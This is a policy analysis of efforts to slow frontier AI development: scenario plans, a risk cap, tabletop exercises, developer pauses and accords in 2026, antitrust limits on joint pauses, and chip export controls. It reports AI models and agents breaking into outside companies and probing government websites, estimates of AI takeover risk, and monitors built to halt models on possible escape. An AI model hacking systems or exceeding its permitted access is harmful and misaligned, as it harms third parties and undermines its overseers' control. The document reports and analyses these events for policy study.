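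The plan needs these measures to work together. For example, if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a country could use the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors miss to train, after about six years, a model that would need all of its chips today. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research. Its plan therefore also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. The group doesn't recommend an indefinite halt, partly because a hidden project could eventually succeed and partly because arms control treaties often collapse within a few decades.

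One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that limits on data centres would fail if researchers could still publish their ideas, because someone might discover a powerful algorithm that runs on modest hardware. The reader would make it a crime to spread such knowledge. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their research, so that rivals and the public can spot dangerous work. One of the scenario's writers replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter limits if governments became willing to impose them. As in Gan's model, publishing reduces what a developer gains by racing, but it also gives everyone else more to build on.

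*5 plan a scenarios*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, divides Plan A into layers covering what states limit, how they check compliance and what incentives they create. Each layer has alternatives. States could build monitoring and remote off switches into chips, or run one joint international project. They could embed evaluators in every company and pause training when a model crosses a capability limit. They could also make developers strictly liable for harm and require them to buy insurance. One suggested combination uses chips to detect training, capability limits to trigger a response and the threat of sabotage to enforce it. If these substitutes work, no particular measure in Plan A is necessary, although the plan may still need some measure in every layer.

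Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act as they realistically might. It is therefore weak evidence about whether an American government would choose such a path. It is stronger evidence about whether the path would work if chosen, though critics also doubt that it would.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a promising training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they reach agreement. If bargaining fails, each side can destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own. The critique argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy. A leader might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI, and no signal of danger would be as clear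 as a missile launch. China might also see no need for the deal if it doesn't expect an American lead of about eight months to be fatal.

One of the scenario's writers answered that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation. If China caught up, its interest in a deal would fall, but American interest would rise. However, both governments have to want the deal at the same time, and a gap that makes one want it may make the other feel it doesn't need one.

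### A cap on risk

A month later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out what the United States could do before any deal with China. The simplest option is to pause temporarily, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. For a longer slowdown, the paper suggests either requiring companies to reserve 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, or barring them from automating AI research with models less than nine months old. Under the most ambitious option, the government would cap the chance that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors with access to the company.

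Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, which is a problem for any safety budget. The 25% rule addresses this by requiring companies to publish the results of the work they count as safety research. A company that secretly used this budget to improve its models would pay for the improvement and share it with its competitors. Companies would therefore have little reason to cheat, and regulators would mainly need to check that they published.

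The cap on risk comes with a worked example, which supplied several of Gan's inputs. In the example, three companies racing through an 18-month takeoff run a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group assumes that a "safety-case regime", in which companies have to show that their work stays below the cap, would cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Under that regime, each company would add about 1% of risk a month.

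The group offers these figures only as examples and has not derived them from evidence about audits. The arithmetic is consistent for a takeoff of 18 months, when three companies each running a 1% risk per month produce a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. But the regime is supposed to slow development. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of about 60%. To hold the total to 40%, the government would have to lower the cap to 0.57%, and lower it further for a longer slowdown.

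A 40% chance of takeover is far from a good outcome, and even this requires competent assessors who resist pressure from the companies, and a government that doesn't use subjective judgements to punish companies it dislikes. Limits on computing power are easier to check and harder to abuse, but they gain most of their time early in the takeoff, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It therefore treats rules for American companies as a way to gain time and experience for an international agreement.

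### What tabletop exercises can test

In a tabletop exercise, participants play the leaders of governments and companies, and facilitators decide what follows from their moves. This can reveal reactions that a lone scenario writer would miss. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, drew on about 25 such exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people.

The best-known game of this kind is Intelligence Rising, in which players guide states and technology companies through the development of advanced AI. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what its facilitators had observed in 43 games over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns suggest that agreements can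 be tipping interventions but need other measures to keep them in place.

Such observations cannot identify a decisive move, because players who sign a treaty may differ in other ways from those who don't. Researchers would have to run otherwise identical games with and without the treaty. If 20% of games ended well without it and 50% with it, they would need about 39 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the treaty raised the share of good endings to 80%, about ten games of each kind would be enough. A decisive move should therefore be fairly easy to detect, at least within the game.

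An intervention that decided a tabletop exercise would be decisive only under the facilitators' rules. Treaties will tend to hold if the facilitators believe that inspectors catch most violations, and to fail if they believe that superintelligence can be hidden in a warehouse. Participants are also likely to be people who already take advanced AI seriously. Ministers who have never thought about it, or who care more about the next election, might play quite differently.

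Scenario designers also influence one another. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, produced five scenarios, including a plateau in AI progress, a concentration of power in companies and a rapid takeoff. It used a systematic method and consulted independent experts, but it also sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects such as *AI 2027*. Agreement among scenarios may therefore reflect shared assumptions. The Centre doesn't claim to predict which future will occur. It uses the scenarios to show how different assumptions create different problems for governments, and for that purpose they need only be plausible.

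### Ranking measures by survey

Surveys can include more people than a scenario team, and everyone answers the same questions. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to assess 27 measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts supported each of these in every area of risk, and each appeared in more than 40% of the experts' preferred combinations.

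The experts rated how much each measure would help, not whether it would be enough. The top three measures all produce information, and none directly limits how fast developers move. Better information slows developers down in some models of a race but not in others, and the ratings don't show how rivals would respond to each measure.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) compared whole combinations of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by generative AI in the media. Members of the public had proposed measures against each harm and rated how much they wanted them. The researchers scored each measure's cost from 1 to 3 and gave a 4 to any measure that one of them considered unworkable.

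Some measures were both cheap and popular. Requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI cost 1 and scored 19.74 out of 21 for public support. Teaching digital literacy in schools scored 18.04 but cost 3. Government legal action against outlets that spread fake news scored 13.92, and at least one researcher thought it unworkable.

The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in just over two billion ways. Barnett and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far. For each combination, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings from the public, judged how severe and widespread the harm still was. Each combination's score was the reduction in harm minus cost plus public support, with an adjustable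 weight on each.

The algorithm selected a few cheap, popular measures when all criteria had equal weight, and many different measures when reducing harm had the most weight. The number of measures a policymaker needs therefore depends partly on how much cost and popularity matter, which an algorithm cannot determine.

The method measures how harmful a story seems to readers, which Barnett and colleagues distinguish from actual harm. A language model asked to rewrite a story under a new policy may also assume that the policy works. The researchers agreed only moderately about costs. They present the results as a starting point for discussion. The study doesn't cover a race among developers or a catastrophe.

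### Checking simulations against the record

Researchers can test some of these judgements by applying the same methods to past policies, but they do so less often than they should. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that simulated society with language models, 15 of which checked only whether the results looked plausible. The benchmark contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents on AI. It tests whether a model can predict which proposals pass, whom they affect, and whether those affected gain or lose.

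Of 558 AI-related bills introduced in the US Congress since 2015, 14 became law. This is a crude measure of political feasibility, because members introduce many bills without expecting a vote, some ideas pass inside larger bills, and the current Congress has not finished its work. But a plan that depends on several new laws should not assume they will pass.

Because so few of these bills pass, someone who predicted that all of them would fail would be right 97% of the time. Le and colleagues therefore average a model's accuracy on proposals that passed with its accuracy on those that failed, so that always predicting failure scores only 0.5. On their wider collection of policies, a model given only the text of a proposal scored 0.80, one also given information about earlier events scored 0.89, and one given only the jurisdiction scored 0.86. Much apparent skill at predicting whether a policy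 will pass may therefore come from knowing where it was proposed.

The researchers also gave separate language models the roles of governments, companies and other actors, each with its own evidence. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China, the US government first wanted to tighten the limits. After the chipmakers offered data and help in lobbying allies, it agreed to adjust the limits instead. A scenario with one author can easily overlook this kind of response. But giving each actor its own model did not make the forecasts more accurate. Without special training, a single model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77 at predicting who would gain or lose, while separate models scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages.

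The simulated actors also reproduced political divisions that the researchers had not asked for. None of the 77 coalitions they formed included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers told the actors to form coalitions across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. A simulation of Plan A could therefore make its central agreement look impossible or fairly likely, depending on one line in the prompt.

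## What developers, their staff and their customers did in 2026

Researchers using models, experiments and scenarios can only assume how a developer would respond when a rival holds back. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back, several times and for weeks at a time, which made the year a rough test of restraint among rivals. The test was uncontrolled because the companies were also seeking investors, fixing similar security failures and following release plans made months earlier.

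### Break-ins, a staff statement and two pauses

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, and on 5 August Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. The four rivals had much the same problem to fix, so any of them might have slowed down regardless of what the others did.

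Within days of OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting a common pace, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

Senior managers as well as ordinary staff signed the statement, among them Amodei, several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. In the trust dilemma,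 a developer that sees a rival's chief scientist sign has some reason to raise *p*, its estimate of the chance that the rival would pace. But the reason is weak, because a company gives up almost nothing by signing.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's new monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Astra still went on sale on 3 September.

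Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents in late July. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher suggested that the employees' statement deserved credit for both pauses. The statement appeared so soon after the first break-in that the timing does not show how much each contributed to the pauses.

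Both companies announced their pauses late. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's restraint works because its rival sees it and responds, and the benefit shrinks the longer the rival takes to learn of it. A rival that learns of a two-week pause after it ends has little left to respond to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that ad hoc decisions to slow down were not enough and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

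### Agreement, another pause and an accord

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in early September. Employees had resigned, and former researchers' warnings were spreading online. One of these researchers, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and said that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade.

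Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), endorsed it an hour later, followed by Altman at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Hassabis chaired Google DeepMind but no longer ran it, so it is unclear how far his support committed Google.

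None of them named a rate. Altman said that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei set an upper limit, saying that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democratic countries slowed by more than their lead over China. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants a common rule would also refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal would not prove Sacks right.

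OpenAI did pause again eight days later, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

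On 29 September, in the middle of that pause, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
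- An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the internal and external reports.

The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

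The accord does not limit how fast a company may train its models, so Gan expects it to leave the race largely intact. It also does little for trust between rivals, because the outside evaluator reports to the audited company's own board. The regular meetings could build trust if the companies used them to tell one another what they were training, but that would raise legal problems.

### Anthropic's delay

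Anthropic went public on 19 November. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had since acted on its own, delaying its next frontier model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that the company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would make it a different kind of restraint from the earlier pauses.

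Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had still been releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its best ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over an American rival, the delay would use up about half of it. It would use up between 12% and 23% of the six to 12 months that he thinks usually separate American from Chinese models. Six weeks is also short compared with the delay of up to 12 months under Gan's common rule, which still left a 47% chance of catastrophe.

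Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, four to six times as long as the 14-day wait his company has adopted alone. There may be practical reasons for the difference, but it gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a developer will accept when its rivals are bound too.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

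OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its own progress on this measure, even though the information is commercially sensitive. This is a concession, but the game models differ on whether letting rivals see a developer's progress encourages or undermines restraint.

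### Did anyone slow down because a rival did?

The main moves of the second half of the year line up as follows:

| One developer's restraint | What others did during it or soon after |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some training for two weeks (disclosed 18 August) | Anthropic discloses a pause of several weeks, citing its own incidents |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models (disclosed around 1 September) | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
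| OpenAI pauses its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Google announces Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and releases it widely in mid-October |
| Anthropic delays its next model to January (announced 30 November) | OpenAI proposes limits for all developers the same day |

No developer publicly said that it was slowing down because a rival had. Anthropic's November delay comes closest. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes it as echoing OpenAI's delays, but Amodei attributed it to Anthropic's own safety standards. OpenAI's training pause did not stop its own launches. On 29 September it presented a new personal assistant and other products, and on 7 October it began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini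 vs Grok* says the releases of early October "did not look like a pause".

The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, but new products are a poor measure of how fast a developer is working. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, abandoned it, and replaced DeepMind's leadership before announcing Argon. OpenAI's pause had begun only ten days before the announcement, so Google must have done nearly all the work before the pause. The announcement shows at most that Google did not hold back a finished model while its rival paused, not that it sped up.

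Google first gave Argon only to selected cybersecurity partners and took part in the government's voluntary early-access process. It released the model widely two weeks later, at a price due to double after 30 November, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. The low opening price suggests that Google was trying to win back customers, and it would probably have done so even if OpenAI had not paused.

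Investors could push a company in either direction. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive not to slow down. But Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day it announced its delay, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before. OpenAI put off its own public offering, saying it had too much safety work to do, yet it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at about the same time. A reputation for care can help a company attract investors, so restraint before a share sale is weak evidence of what the company would do later.

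Outsiders also cannot see most of the work. A developer can pause its largest run and use the chips for smaller experiments, as OpenAI did in August. It may also have other reasons to train less. Siddiqui notes that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

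To settle the question, an outsider would need to know when each developer planned to start its large training runs and when it actually started them. Evaluators working inside the companies could learn these dates. Until someone publishes them, the record is consistent both with rivals ignoring the pauses and with the small response that Gan's model predicts. It does not support the stronger claim that one developer's restraint leads the others to stop.

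### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company at the frontier could make its rivals more careful too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. His most detailed example is recruiting. Whenever a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He claims a similar effect on customers and the media, but only "sometimes".

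The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows when this could work. Suppose a developer that paces while its rival races gains *r* in recruits, customers and reputation at the rival's expense. Its payoff rises from 0 to *r*, and the rival's falls from 4 to 4 − *r*. Once *r* exceeds 1, pacing is better whatever the rival does, and no law is needed to make both developers pace. In general, *r* has to exceed what a developer gains by racing. If skipping a practice would gain a developer only 0.1, because the practice hardly slows it down, a small reputational reward is enough to spread the practice.

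The practice that spread fastest in 2026 was giving independent evaluators employee-like access, which need not slow research much. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. On 29 September six companies agreed to a weaker version in the White House accord. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Both companies had also built systems that can halt a model's work when monitors detect a possible escape. Longer training delays, which slow research much more, did not spread comparably.

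But recruiting can't explain how quickly OpenAI followed. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay two and a half hours after it appeared, too soon for any candidate to have turned OpenAI down over it. Public attention, pressure from existing staff and the threat of legislation are more likely causes. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the practice spread partly because a government might have imposed something harsher.

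On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect exists but doubts that its benefits outweigh the harm. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to influence others, so it draws them into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he thinks the "top" is still far from good enough. Amodei concedes that leading strengthens the effect but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that it has done so only sometimes, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can pull others up from second place.

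He also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, and that the companies they turn down may then overrate its importance. He thinks the companies have given the evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive. Companies can therefore adopt a practice in name but water it down, and outsiders may find this hard to notice.

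Current employees had a more direct influence. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. But according to Basu, the New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the first break-ins. The researchers may have succeeded in September because the break-ins had by then made the danger public and proved the earlier warnings right.

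Customers gave developers little reason to slow down. Less than two months after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, it could not meet demand for Astra. ChatGPT's subscribers suffer no direct harm when an unreleased model attacks another company, so they lack the motive to leave that restrains developers in Bashir and colleagues' model. For customers as a group, *r* may even be negative if a careful developer falls behind on quality.

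### The legal obstacle to a joint pause

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a federal antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies agreed, mainly on 12 September, to slow development, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They trace the agreement's beginnings to the employees' statement in July. As Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself.

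The legal question predates the suit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause has the form of such an agreement.

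His example is a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low. If they all sign a contract, the risk is high. If each contracts separately with a shared auditor that triggers the pauses, the risk is in between. The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

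Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. When engineers banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected their argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages if the company lost, and state attorneys general, whom federal promises of leniency do not bind.

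Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some kinds of safety conversation. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but answered that "we do not believe we need to wait" for an exemption or legislation. The two positions are partly compatible, because a developer needs no exemption to admit evaluators, improve its monitoring or pause its own training, all of which developers did in 2026. Developers may need one, however, to agree on a joint speed limit with mutual inspections. The law may therefore be one reason the executives publicly agreed that development should slow but never agreed on a rate, though competition alone could also explain it.

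Smaller developers have their own objection to a waiver. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power and money. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is six months behind the leaders and expects a freeze to let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market.

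This objection is strongest against a freeze that binds everybody. A limit that applied only beyond the current frontier would let followers catch up. But it could bring more companies to the frontier, which makes a race more dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be a cleaner solution. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and inspections would no longer be evidence against them. Unless a court decides that safety can justify a joint pause, American developers therefore seem to need some act of government before they can adopt a binding, verified pause, even if all of them want one.

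## What states did: chip controls, legislation and talks between the United States and China

An American law could allow American developers to agree on a pause, or order them to pause, but it could not bind developers in China. To influence AI development there, the United States has relied mainly on controlling the supply of chips since 2022, which makes export controls the longest real trial of a single intervention.

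### How chip controls are meant to work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and a year later it tightened both restrictions. According to BIS, the department's export-control bureau, the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips or manufacture its own. Nearly all the companies that can design such chips, produce them or build the manufacturing equipment are in the United States or allied countries. Developers need computing power to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a country short of chips should fall behind.

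ChinaTalk reports that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead, if every doubling counts the same.

The actual lead is about half as long. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it shrank while the controls were in force.

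### How Chinese developers responded

Some chips reached China illegally. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls. The Institute for Progress projected in 2025 that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which cites the projection, puts the Bureau of Industry and Security's yearly budget for chip controls at about $50 million.

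Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, because American law restricted chip sales but not remote use of chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an IFP estimate that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, about a million of them in foreign data centres. IFP forecasts 8.8 million for 2027, including 2.8 million abroad.

Chinese companies are also making their own chips, but far too few. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The site now has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to access data quickly. Epoch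 AI expects Huawei's output to reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China can supply in 2028.

Chinese chips are already useful for running finished models. DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training models on Chinese chips is harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

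Chip scarcity also encourages developers to use chips more efficiently. In November, the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters (learned numbers). Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. ChinaTalk doubts that such gains give China a lasting advantage, because American developers can adopt them too and have more chips to use in finding their own.

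Publishing a model's weights is another way to cope with a chip shortage. As Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains, a Chinese developer that cannot serve all its customers can let foreign companies, which can buy Nvidia chips freely, run the model instead. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged releases that nobody can undo. Anthropic points out that users of open weights can remove the model's safeguards.

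Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, has probably helped most. IFP estimates that it recovers about half of the 13 months. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since hidden more of its models' reasoning and become better at detecting such campaigns. It says this cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the new defences. Customers can also still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes on their computers.

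### The rule of 19 November 2026

The latest American rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity at Horinger. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts serving such a customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Companies that already provide this service have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

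Moonshot is particularly exposed because it relies heavily on computing power rented overseas. One insider estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around mid-2027, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. The company is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Z.AI's next flagship, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, though better defences against distillation had already delayed it. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and the rule is only two weeks old.

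The effect on China as a whole may be smaller. If China lost all 2.8 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected it to rent in 2027, its total would fall from 8.8 to 6 million, or by about half a doubling. At three months per doubling, that is less than two months of progress. Developers that rent their chips would bear most of the loss.

The rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about it.

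The United States has loosened some controls while tightening others. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Chinese developers have therefore never faced the controls at full strength for long, and four years of experience show little about what strict, stable controls would achieve.

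### Slowing a rival and making AI safe

Even perfect chip controls would not be enough for a good outcome. The break-ins of 2026 involved American models, and a weaker China would not have prevented any of them. Controls can at most give American developers more time, which they or their government must then choose to use for safety.

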